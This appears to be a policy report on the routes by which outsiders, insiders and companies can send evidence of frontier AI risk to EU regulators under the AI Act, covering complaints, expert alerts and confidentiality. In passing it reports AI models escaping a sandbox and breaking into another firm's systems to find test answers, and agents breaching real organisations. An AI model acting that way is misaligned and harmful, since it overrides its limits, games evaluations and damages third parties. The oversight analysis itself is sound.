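# How outside researchers, whistleblowers and the public can bring evidence of frontier AI risk to regulators

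## Who holds evidence of AI risk, and what a route to a regulator consists of

Governments that regulate advanced artificial intelligence depend on others for much of their evidence. A model's developer runs the tests, keeps the records and decides what to release. The first people to notice a danger are often the developer's staff, its business customers, or outsiders who use or study the model. A route is any way of getting such evidence to a public authority. These routes now matter in practice in the European Union, where the European Commission has been able to enforce the 2024 AI Act against the makers of the most capable models since 2 August 2026.

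### Models, systemic risk and the AI Office

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies and politicians use the term freely, but the legal definitions in Article 3 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, do not include it. The Commission comes closest in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers that refers to the state-of-the-art models "at any given point in time". The models that qualify change quickly. In 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for model developers gave OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus as examples, but newer models have since overtaken both. The experts' statement is on a website about the Act run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit.

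The Act applies to a wider class, general-purpose AI models. Article 3 defines one as a model that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into a variety of products. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, lists GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a model becomes an AI system when someone adds further parts such as a user interface, so a chatbot is a system and the trained network underneath it is a model. This distinction affects which authority is in charge and which form a complainant may use. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, though some of the most worrying evidence may concern models at that stage. Constantin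 (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, and noted that lawyers dispute how far the Act extends.

Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models. Article 3 ties it to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the models. Because capability is hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point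 operations (basic calculations on decimal numbers). The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an expert warning. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the code of practice must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

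All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source releases. According to the Future of Life Institute's overview of enforcement, providers whose models pose systemic risk must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

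The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, enforces these duties with four main powers. Under Article 91 it can request documents and other information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either because the provider's information was insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. Under Article 93 it can request that a provider comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101 it can fine a provider for, among other things, ignoring such a request, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under procedural rules from July 2026, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can demand access to source code, model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and everything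 the provider's own employees can reach. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if it finds that there appears at first sight to be an infringement.

The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with providers its "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. It nevertheless sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned safety, security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

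The Office therefore depends heavily on what providers tell it. It is also small for the job. AP reported in July 2026 that it was gaining 38 staff, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a finding by the group Pour Demain that the Office's projected staffing and budget looked inadequate. Outside evidence can show officials which model to ask about, give them grounds for an evaluation, or contradict a provider's answer. Contradicting an answer can also expose the provider to a fine, because supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information is itself a ground for one.

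### Six holders of evidence

An employee of the developer can often show what the company knew, typically through internal test results, safety reviews, or messages in which managers decided to release a model anyway. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) warn in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that the information leading up to a serious incident is often dispersed, and that it may be lost, overwritten or fragmented by the time the developer learns of the incident. An employee who saw that information at the time may be the only remaining witness. But one engineer in a large company sees only part of its work, and may not know that another team fixed the problem.

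A contracted tester is an outside specialist whom the developer hires to probe a model, often before release. Such a tester may have results from versions the public never gets, perhaps with the safeguards off, and knows what the developer learned from the tests and when. But the contract is likely to restrict what the tester may disclose and to whom. Contracted testers count as insiders, as do current and former employees, other contractors and anyone else with a professional connection to the developer. The Commission also regards shareholders and members of management bodies as professionally connected, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026).

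The next holder of evidence is the downstream provider, a company that builds an AI system on a general-purpose model. It receives documentation that ordinary customers do not, and the Future of Life Institute argues that this documentation and the provider's working familiarity with the model put it in a unique position to support enforcement. It can check the documentation against the model's behaviour in its product, and it may notice when an update changes that behaviour. But it also needs the model, and PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that filing against its own supplier is as much a commercial decision as a legal one.

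A model can harm a company that has no relationship with its developer. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes two cases from the summer of 2026. An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain it) and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for answers to a test. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, because a misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. Victims of such breaches hold server logs, timestamps and traces of the intrusion, which are strong evidence of what happened and how, but may not show that the intruder was an AI model or who developed it.

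An outside researcher studies a model without being employed by its developer or under contract to it. One at a university with ordinary access uses the same interface as any paying customer. The researcher's evidence consists of prompts, outputs and success rates over many trials, and it is valuable because a regulator can repeat the experiment. The researcher can show, for example, that a model gives dangerous help in 40 of 100 attempts, but cannot see how the developer trained it, whether internal tests had found the same thing, or what anyone did about it. The developer may also change the model before the regulator tries the prompts.

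Users have conversations, screenshots and their own account of what followed. A single transcript is usually weak evidence about a model, because the same question may get a different answer the next day and users rarely know which version of the model they used. A thousand similar transcripts are stronger evidence, but someone has to collect them.

Researchers, users and harmed companies mostly have evidence of what a model does, while employees and contracted testers have evidence of what the developer knew and did. Downstream providers have some of both. The difference matters because someone can show convincingly that a model is dangerous and still be unable to say which rule, if any, its developer has broken.

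### Four kinds of submission

Authorities sort what they receive by its legal form, and the form affects who may send it.

- With a complaint, the sender alleges that a named party has broken a rule. A software company might file one because the provider of its underlying model never supplied the required documentation.
- An expert alert is a formal warning from a body of appointed specialists, and in the EU it takes the form of a qualified alert from the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. Under Article 90 the panel need not allege a breach, so a reasoned suspicion that a model gives usable help with a biological weapon could be enough.
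- A protected report is a disclosure by an insider whom the law shields from retaliation. An engineer might tell an authority that the company concealed a failed safety test, and the company could not then lawfully dismiss the engineer for doing so.
- An incident report is a notice to an authority that a specified harmful or dangerous event has happened, and in the code of practice the developers who sign recognise that filing one is no admission of wrongdoing. A developer whose model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, for example, has two days to notify the AI Office, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

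One event can lead to all four. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, the developer might have to file an incident report, an employee who had warned about the sandbox might make a protected report, a downstream provider might complain that the developer had neglected its security duties, and the scientific panel might send an alert about the model's capabilities.

### Six features of a route

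Six questions are enough to describe any route and to compare it with another.

1. Who may file? The conditions a person must meet are called standing. They can be very wide, as in the right of "any natural or legal person" to complain to a national market surveillance authority, which Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* reproduces from Article 85 of the Act, or they can admit a single class of company.
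2. About what? A route for complaints about AI systems may be useless to someone whose evidence concerns the model underneath.
3. Can the sender stay anonymous? Anonymity means that the authority itself does not know who wrote. Confidentiality is weaker: officials know the name and undertake not to pass it on. The AI Office accepts anonymous reports from insiders but requires complainants to identify themselves.
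4. Must the authority reply? A reply can be anything from an automatic reference number to a reasoned decision. Under the July 2026 procedural rules, a downstream provider whose complaint led to proceedings has a chance to give its views before the Commission closes them without a penalty.
5. What protection does the sender get? Dismissal is the obvious danger for an employee, but a researcher may fear a lawsuit or the loss of an account. Documents carry risks as well. People who volunteer them for formal proceedings thereby agree, under the same procedural rules, that the accused provider's side may gain access to them, subject to safeguards for business secrets and other confidential information.
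6. Are outcomes published? Without publication, the next person with similar evidence cannot tell whether sending it is worth the trouble. As Mondaq notes, the Commission has not publicly named the recipients of its first safety requests.

### No route, an unpublished route, and a route that excludes the sender

A person who says "there is no way to report this" may be describing any of three situations, each of which needs a different solution.

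A country may have no route at all, either because no authority is responsible for AI models or because the responsible authority has no power to take evidence of AI risk from anybody. People can still send a letter, but nobody has the job of acting on it. Fixing this generally takes legislation.

In other cases a route exists but the authority has not published its address, conditions and procedure, and a web page can be enough to fix this. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office monitors concerns raised by national regulators and EU citizens (*Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*). Evidence can apparently reach the Office that way, but a citizen can't learn from this remark where to send it or what will happen next. The national authorities may be another example. Member states had to designate them, along with a single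 point of contact, by 2 August 2025, but Marcelin found that the Commission's list in March 2026 had contact points for only eight of the 27 member states. Residents of the other 19 were due to gain a right to complain, but the list gave them no one to send a complaint to, though some of those countries may have published an address elsewhere.

The remaining possibility is that a route is published but its conditions exclude the sender. Suppose a university researcher concludes that a provider has neglected its duty to assess systemic risks. The AI Office's general complaints tool does not accept allegations about that duty, and the channel that does accept them is open only to downstream providers, so the researcher can use neither. The obstacle is the rule on who may complain or what they may complain about, so a new web page would not help. There may be a defensible reason for the rule,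 such as protecting a small office from too many weak complaints, but whether that reason is good enough depends on what evidence the rule keeps out.

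## Complaints to the EU AI Office and the evidence they exclude

Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone complain about a breach of the Act, and Article 89(2) lets downstream providers complain about the company that supplies their model. The AI Office has published a procedure for each type of complaint.

### Article 85 and the general complaints tool

To complain under Article 85, a person needs only "grounds to consider" that an infringement has occurred, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide from the law firm Steptoe, adds that complainants need no specific interest, so they don't have to prove that the breach harmed them.

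Complaints can go only to "the relevant market surveillance authority", the body that checks AI systems on the market. For most systems this is a national authority. For two groups of systems it is the AI Office, which now has exclusive competence over them under Article 75. The current wording comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

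The first group is systems built on a general-purpose model that the provider, or another company in its corporate group, developed. ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's own models, is an example. The second is systems within a very large online platform or search engine, such as YouTube or Google Search. National authorities still handle some systems that would otherwise fall in the first group: AI in products with their own EU safety laws, AI for critical infrastructure, AI for the courts, and certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. PPC Land noticed that the AI Office's tool lists fewer of these exceptions than the law does, so anyone with a borderline case should check the law itself.

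The complaints tool is a web form. According to the European Commission's page about the tool, complainants must identify themselves, give contact details, name the country where the incident occurred and describe the alleged infringement in detail. They may write in any official EU language and attach documents. Anonymous reports go through a separate channel for insiders, the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

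After submitting a complaint, the complainant receives a reference number to use in later correspondence. The Office promises to treat the complaint confidentially and to tell the complainant if it falls outside the Office's remit. If the complainant agrees beforehand, the Office may refer the complaint to a national market surveillance authority or to a body that enforces fundamental rights.

The law requires little of the Office when it receives a complaint. Under Article 85, an authority must take complaints into account in its market surveillance and handle them under its own procedures. The article sets no deadline and gives the complainant no right to an investigation or a reasoned decision. But the new Article 75a lets officials use their powers over AI systems after receiving a complaint, even before they open an investigation. Those powers include inspecting a company's premises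 and ordering it to explain its system.

The page also lists complaints that the Office will not take through the form. These include breaches of national law or of other EU laws, and every infringement of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties of model providers. Article 85 itself has no such exception, since it covers infringements of "this Regulation" as a whole. The Office probably excludes these complaints because Article 88 reserves enforcement of the model rules to the Commission. When the AI Office enforces those rules, it is not acting as a market surveillance authority, so on this reading Article 85 gives nobody a right to complain to it about them.

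### The channel for downstream providers

Complaints about alleged breaches of Articles 53 to 55 go through a separate channel, which the Commission opened on 31 July 2026. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers all the duties in those articles, including technical documentation, copyright policy, incident reports and the assessment of systemic risks. The accused provider must have placed the model on the EU market.

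Complainants download a template, complete and sign it, and email it to a dedicated address at the AI Office. Under Article 89(2), the complaint must give a point of contact for the model's provider, describe the facts, name the provisions at issue and explain why the complainant thinks the provider broke them. The Commission also asks complainants to explain why they qualify as downstream providers and to supply enough information for officials to assess the allegation. Supporting evidence is welcome but optional. As with the general tool, complainants must identify themselves, and they receive a reference number. The Commission says it will examine what it receives and will tell complainants if their complaint is ineligible or outside its remit.

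PPC Land reports that, under the privacy statement for this channel, the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after it closes the file and then transfers the file to its historical archives. It will not process a complaint that lacks the mandatory details. Case handlers elsewhere in the Commission, national authorities and outside experts who assist with monitoring may see the file. The accused company may also see it when exercising its rights of defence. The promise of confidentiality therefore protects a complaint from public disclosure, but complainants cannot count on it to keep their names from the developer.

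### A researcher with evidence of an unassessed risk

Suppose a university researcher finds that a new model gives usable help with making a dangerous pathogen. The researcher has the prompts, the outputs and the success rate over several hundred attempts, and a colleague at another university has repeated the result. The developer's public safety report covers biological risks but leaves out this one. The researcher concludes that the developer failed to assess a systemic risk, which would breach Article 55.

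Whatever a complaint form allows, the researcher's evidence does not show what the developer did. If a public report omits a risk, that suggests nobody assessed it, but the developer may have done so in a confidential document. Only the AI Office can easily find out, by requesting that document under Article 91. The evidence is therefore better suited to prompting an inquiry than to proving an infringement.

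Anyone can complain under Article 85, including the researcher, but the complaints tool does not cover this allegation. The tool is for AI systems, and the allegation concerns a model. The allegation also rests on Article 55, which the tool's page names as excluded. That exclusion would apply even if the researcher had run every test through the developer's own chatbot.

The allegation qualifies under Article 89(2) because it concerns the right duty and a model on the EU market, and the researcher can support it with reasons and data. This time the researcher is ineligible, because they are not a downstream provider.

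A researcher might qualify as a downstream provider, because the Act defines the term more loosely than it sounds. The Future of Life Institute notes that a downstream provider is anyone who provides an AI system that integrates an AI model. A provider can be an individual or a public body, can offer the system for free, and can qualify by putting it into service for its own use. Many universities run student chatbots built on commercial AI models. A university that developed such a chatbot and runs it under its own name has a plausible claim to be a downstream provider, and could file the complaint itself with the researcher's results attached.

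A researcher who built a small application just to gain the right to complain would have a weaker claim to that right. The Act does not apply to systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so a laboratory test tool would probably not count. An application genuinely offered to the public might, but the researcher would then take on a provider's legal duties, and the Commission could still find them ineligible to complain.

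Outsiders could instead find a company that already builds on the model and is willing to sign the complaint. Article 89(2) doesn't require downstream providers to have produced the evidence themselves, and they may include any information they consider relevant. But the company would have to put its name on an accusation against its supplier, probably over a risk that doesn't affect its own product.

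### Complaining about the product instead of the model

If the developer also sells a chatbot that runs on the model, the researcher might complain about the chatbot. The chatbot falls within the first group in Article 75, so the complaint would go to the AI Office under Article 85. It must allege a breach of a duty that applies to AI systems. The table lists the main duties, with dates from the European Parliament and Council's amendments and Osborne Clarke's consolidated text.

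| Duty | When it applies | Evidence that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5, banned practices | Now | An image generator repeatedly produces sexual images of real people without their consent |
| Article 50, transparency | Since 2 August 2026; providers of older generative systems had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output | Images from the product carry no marking as AI-generated |
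| Requirements for high-risk systems in listed uses | From 2 December 2027 | A system for a listed use is inaccurate or easy to attack |
| Requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products | From 2 August 2028 | The same, but the AI Office is generally not the authority in charge |

The pathogen evidence does not fit any of these. Article 5 bans a short list of practices that does not include giving dangerous scientific help. Article 50 is about telling people when they are dealing with AI or its output. The high-risk requirements do not apply yet, and when they do, they will cover systems for particular uses and products, which may not include a general chatbot.

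Other findings would fit Article 5 better. The 2026 amendments added a ban on systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems not designed for this purpose if the output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards against it. An outside researcher can show that an output is reproducible. Evidence that a chatbot manipulates its users might also fit, because Article 5 prohibits some kinds of harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is also one of the systemic risks that developers must assess under the code of practice. The maximum fine for breaching Article 5 is 7% of a company's worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher, which is more than twice the maximum for breaching the model rules.

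A complaint about the product is at best indirectly useful for raising risks of cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical or biological weapons. If the researcher has a separate, valid complaint about the chatbot, such as missing marks on its images, they could attach the pathogen results as background. The same Office enforces the model rules, and Article 75a allows officials to use what they collect in a product case for any purpose of the AI Act, so they could start asking questions about the model. But they are not obliged to, and if the complaint is really about Article 55, they can reject it as outside the form's scope.

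### What happens to the evidence

The European Commission's procedural rules of July 2026, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, apply to evidence about a model if it ends up in proceedings that could lead to a fine. The developer has no right to see the file until the Commission sends it the preliminary findings, which set out the case against the developer.

From then on, the developer receives every document that the findings mention, after the Commission has removed business secrets and other confidential information. A few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts working for the developer can see nearly everything else on the file without redactions. The developer must give the Commission their names in advance, and none of them may be the developer's employees. They may not show the documents to anyone outside the arrangement, and they must tell the Commission if they go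 to work for the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation. They cannot see the Commission's internal documents or its correspondence with national authorities.

In exceptional circumstances the Commission can withhold a document even from these outside advisers. To do so, it must decide that disclosure would probably harm the party who submitted the document, and that this harm outweighs the document's importance for the developer's defence. The test leaves out harm to the public, which is odd because the document might be a working set of prompts for making a pathogen. The Commission could still treat such prompts as confidential information and redact them from the developer's copy, but the developer needs them to fix the model.

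Under Article 9(2), people who volunteer documents accept this access, and the Commission must tell them that it may grant access. The article covers material the Commission obtained "for the purposes of proceedings". It's unclear whether that includes evidence that arrived months before proceedings began, so it's safer for senders to assume that it does.

The sender can still claim confidentiality for parts of a document. The Commission may set a deadline for the sender to list the confidential passages, give reasons for each one and supply a redacted version. If the sender misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the whole document as non-confidential. If officials disagree with a claim, they must tell the sender that they intend to disclose the passage, and the sender has one week to object. The Commission can then overrule the objection in a reasoned decision, but must wait at least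 another week before disclosing anything.

These rules pose little danger to a researcher whose evidence consists of prompts and outputs. The danger is much greater if the file includes an email from a worried employee of the developer, because the wording may identify the employee even without a name. Identifying details are best left out of the original submission. The Commission asks complainants not to include personal data about other people unless strictly necessary.

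Product cases follow separate rules. Under Article 75d, the company gets access to the file on terms it negotiates with the AI Office, and if they can't agree, the Office decides. The Office must publish its decisions in these cases, including the names of the parties and any penalty. Article 101, on fines for model providers, doesn't require publication and provides only for informing the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of member state representatives.

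Article 6(1) gives a downstream provider that has complained the right to be heard before the Commission closes a case. The provider has no right to see the file or to comment on the preliminary findings. The right to be heard does not apply if the Commission reads the complaint and decides not to open proceedings.

Under Article 6(2), the Commission may reopen a closed case if the decision to close it rested on incorrect or incomplete information, or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. Outside evidence could establish either of these. The Commission has at least five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, so time is not a major obstacle.

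### Other ways to reach the Office

The Act's preamble gives the AI Office more freedom than the complaint forms suggest. According to the European Commission's *Recital 162*, the Office should be able to investigate model providers on its own initiative, following its monitoring, or at the request of national authorities. Article 92 also lets the Office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, wording that leaves room for other prompts. Officials may therefore lawfully act on the researcher's evidence, but the researcher has no right to make them consider it and no published address for sending it.

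The researcher could ask the AI Act Service Desk, which the Commission opened in October 2025, where such evidence should go. The European Commission's *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* (2025) describes the desk as support for implementing the Act. It takes questions about the rules, but asking one does not amount to filing a complaint.

National authorities offer a better chance. They have no power over models themselves, but Article 88(2) lets them ask the Commission to use its powers against a model provider when they need this for their own work. The Future of Life Institute has suggested that a researcher could use Article 85 to complain about a model to the authority in their own country, which must take the complaint into account and could then ask the Commission to act. This works if the "relevant" authority is the one in the complainant's country.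 If it is instead the one that supervises the system in question, there may be no relevant authority for a complaint that concerns only a model. The Institute adopts the first, broader reading but says it still needs confirmation in practice, and it wrote before the AI Office excluded Articles 53 to 55 from its own form. That exclusion does not bind national authorities, but it suggests that the Commission prefers the narrower reading.

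In some countries the authority may send people back to the AI Office. Latvia's central bank does this on its page *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, which directs complainants to the Office's forms and explains that the general one is for systems under the Office's direct supervision. In other countries it is hard to find an authority at all, because the Commission's list of contact points has gaps.

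The researcher can improve the odds by complaining about a product that the national authority supervises. For example, it would supervise a local company's tutoring app that runs on the model, because the company did not develop the model. If the app gives the same dangerous answers, the authority has a product to examine and perhaps a reason to ask the Commission about the underlying model. The authority still needs a rule that the app might have broken, and the high-risk requirements that would most often supply one do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

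National authorities can also ask the AI Office to look at a system under its exclusive competence, such as the developer's own chatbot. The Office must reply within four months, stating either that it will use its powers or why it will not. The reply goes to the national contact point, not to the person who first raised the matter. Article 88(2) sets no such deadline for requests about models.

The remaining option is an ordinary letter. Under Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, anyone may write to the EU's institutions in one of the languages of the treaties and must receive an answer in the same language. A short note saying that officials have read the letter would arguably satisfy this duty. The Commission does not have to investigate, give reasons for doing nothing, or treat the letter as a complaint under the AI Act.

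If no answer comes, the researcher can go to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about maladministration by EU institutions. Any EU citizen or resident can complain under Article 228 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Ombudsman can examine the Commission's conduct, such as an unanswered letter or a refusal to explain where evidence should go. The Ombudsman has no authority over the developer and cannot rule on whether the model is dangerous or order the Commission to open a case.

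### Should anyone be able to complain about a model?

There are reasonable grounds for reserving the right to complain for downstream providers. They know the model and its documentation, so their complaints are more likely to contain something that officials can check. Members of the public would mostly send single conversations, and the AI Office's staff would have to read each one, decide whether it was eligible and reply. The office is small, and the most popular models have users in every member state. A competitor or a campaign group could also file dozens of complaints to damage a company, and cases could take a long time to close if every complainant had the right to a hearing first.

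The legislators also had a limited purpose in mind. Recital 162 presents complaints by downstream providers as support for the Office's monitoring, not as a remedy for people who have suffered harm. Supporters of this view can argue that the Office needs good information from a few sources, and that the scientific panel can bring in independent expertise.

The argument about documentation is persuasive for Article 53, which governs what a model provider must give the companies that build on its model. Those companies know better than anyone whether they received the documentation. The argument is much weaker for Article 55, which concerns systemic risk. Many companies with the right to complain, such as one that uses a model to summarise invoices, have no particular insight into whether the developer tested the model for help with pathogens, and no business reason to find out. An academic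 specialist in biosecurity may know far more but has no right to complain.

The Act also applies the argument about workload inconsistently. Anyone may complain about ChatGPT as a product, or about the AI in YouTube, and those complaints go to the same small Office. The Office filters them in ordinary ways, by requiring complainants to give their names, describe the breach in detail and stay within the scope of the form. Complaints through the downstream channel must also give reasons and enough information to assess the claim. A researcher with several hundred documented trials could meet that standard more easily than many companies.

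The danger of delay is a good reason not to give every complainant a hearing, but it doesn't justify refusing their evidence, because the Commission could accept a submission without giving its sender any role in the case. It could require a named author, exact prompts, the model version and a success rate, and reject anything that lacked them. Some weak submissions would get through, and reading them would take time from other work. But the Office could reject a bad submission within minutes, whereas it may never learn of good evidence if people have no way to send it.

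## Expert alerts from the EU scientific panel and whether outsiders can feed them

The scientific panel can issue a qualified alert without alleging that a developer broke a rule, so these alerts suit the evidence that outside researchers usually have. The Commission appoints the panel's 60 independent experts under Article 68 to advise the AI Office and national authorities. Researchers who are not on the panel cannot issue an alert, but they may be able to supply the evidence for one.

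### How a qualified alert works

Under Article 90, the panel can issue an alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Article 51 conditions for systemic risk. The second ground would be useful if a company released a model as capable as the leading ones and the Commission had not yet classified it as posing systemic risk.

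An alert must give a point of contact for the model's provider, describe the relevant facts and explain why the panel issued it. The panel may add anything else it considers relevant, including "information gathered on its own initiative" (European Commission's online edition of the Act). The panel does not have to name the people who supplied its facts.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed procedure. Members can start preparing an alert at any time, without a request from the AI Office. To issue it, they need a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 votes on a panel of 60. The threshold is based on all members rather than votes cast, so an alert could fail because too few members responded. The panel's rules of procedure may reduce this risk, because they must cover voting by "silence procedure", in which members who raise no objection by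 a deadline normally count as agreeing.

The panel sends the alert through a secure interface that the AI Office must provide. Members can also use it to correct, modify, withdraw or close an alert. The interface is for the panel's own alerts and does not give the public a way to send evidence.

The Office then has two weeks from the day it receives a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93, which let it demand information, evaluate the model or request measures from the provider. If it asks for more information, the alert counts as incomplete until the answer arrives, and the regulation sets no limit on how often the Office can ask. An urgent alert could therefore take much longer than two weeks.

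If the Office decides against using its powers, it closes the alert. It isn't expressly required to explain this decision, although it must give reasons when it refuses to obtain a developer's documents for the panel. If it decides to use its powers, it must first inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board. The panel's Secretariat, which the Office runs jointly with the Commission's Joint Research Centre, then appoints three panel members to advise on the measures.

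An alert thus requires the Office to make a decision but not to take action. *Recital 163*, in the Act's preamble, goes slightly further than Article 90. It describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations, whereas Article 90 provides only that the European Commission "may" use its powers. An alert still carries more weight than a complaint under Article 85, which sets no deadline for a decision.

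An evaluation under Article 92 is probably the most useful response to evidence of a dangerous capability. The Office must consult the Board first, and it may begin with a structured dialogue about the developer's own tests and safeguards. Under the European Commission's procedural rules of July 2026, the Office can make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators tried. Otherwise, if the evaluators were checking an outsider's prompts, the developer might see them and block only those prompts without fixing the underlying weakness.

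An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. The provider would then have extra duties. But an alert may not be enough in an emergency, because the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings only if there appears to be an infringement. An alert can be right about a danger without identifying an infringement.

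### Requests for a developer's documents

The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain documents or information from a developer. Only a rapporteur, the member in charge of a particular task, can make the request, and a third of the members (20 on a full panel) must approve it. The rapporteur must show that the task cannot be done without the material and that the request goes no further than necessary.

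The AI Office again has two weeks from receiving a complete request to weigh the panel's need against the protection of trade secrets, and it may refuse. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task can see the material. They have access for a limited time, and only after the rapporteur has explained how they will keep the material confidential. The other panel members may therefore have to vote on an alert without having read the documents behind it.

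The panel could use this power to find out whether a developer knew about a danger that an outside researcher had demonstrated. But the Secretariat appoints the rapporteur who can make a request, and the regulation doesn't make clear whether members who start an alert on their own initiative will have a rapporteur. Those members may need the Secretariat's cooperation before they can ask for any documents.

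Outside evidence is therefore most valuable at the start, when panel members suspect a risk but have no access to the company's records. A repeatable experiment could give them enough to issue an alert without any documents from the developer.

### What the Commission has published about outside evidence

The 2025 regulation gives the panel one explicit way to hear from non-members. The panel may hold thematic hearings with stakeholders to gather evidence, including evidence for alerts. At least three members must request a hearing, after which the chair may ask the Secretariat to organise it. A researcher can suggest a hearing to members but has no right to one.

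The Secretariat must publish who took part in a hearing and its conclusions. Hearings are therefore a poor place to present a working method for making a pathogen, or evidence from someone who wants to stay anonymous, though they are a reasonable place to discuss topics such as how models evade monitoring.

The regulation does not forbid panel members from accepting unsolicited evidence, but it gives outsiders no procedure for submitting it and requires no one to acknowledge it or read it by a deadline. Such a procedure could be in the panel's rules of procedure, which must explain how the panel carries out its tasks and be available on a Commission website.

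On 24 November 2026, the European Commission's page about the panel, last updated on 5 November, listed the 60 members and linked to their biographies, their declarations of interest, and the declarations of confidentiality and commitment that members sign. It gave no address for submitting evidence and did not include the rules of procedure, which may be on another page or may not have been adopted yet. Their absence from this page does not mean that the panel refuses outside evidence.

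The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) listed an address for the panel, intended for questions from people interested in applying. A researcher could try sending evidence there, but the call doesn't indicate that anyone would pass it to the panel or that anyone still reads the mailbox.

A procedure for outsiders to submit evidence might not need new legislation. The panel adopts its rules by simple majority, but the Secretariat must propose them and agree to them. Together, the panel and the Secretariat could add a submission procedure to the rules and publish an address for evidence.

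### What the panel has done so far

The European Commission announced the scientific panel's members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. They serve renewable two-year terms. Most work in academia, and they include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who both helped draft the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

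On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Members also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI, and whether people can still monitor what models are doing. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, took part.

The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to answer questions about every instance of a model breaching containment. The Office also asked whether the EU was affected and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security.

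Virkkunen revealed the requests to journalists in Lisbon, and ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) dates them to the previous Friday, 6 November. She said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A panel that saw only official reports would presumably have had the same gaps, so its members have good reason to look elsewhere for evidence.

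The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, at its second regular meeting. AI Office staff described their first enforcement actions and the areas where they wanted scientific advice, and invited members to suggest topics of their own. Members discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

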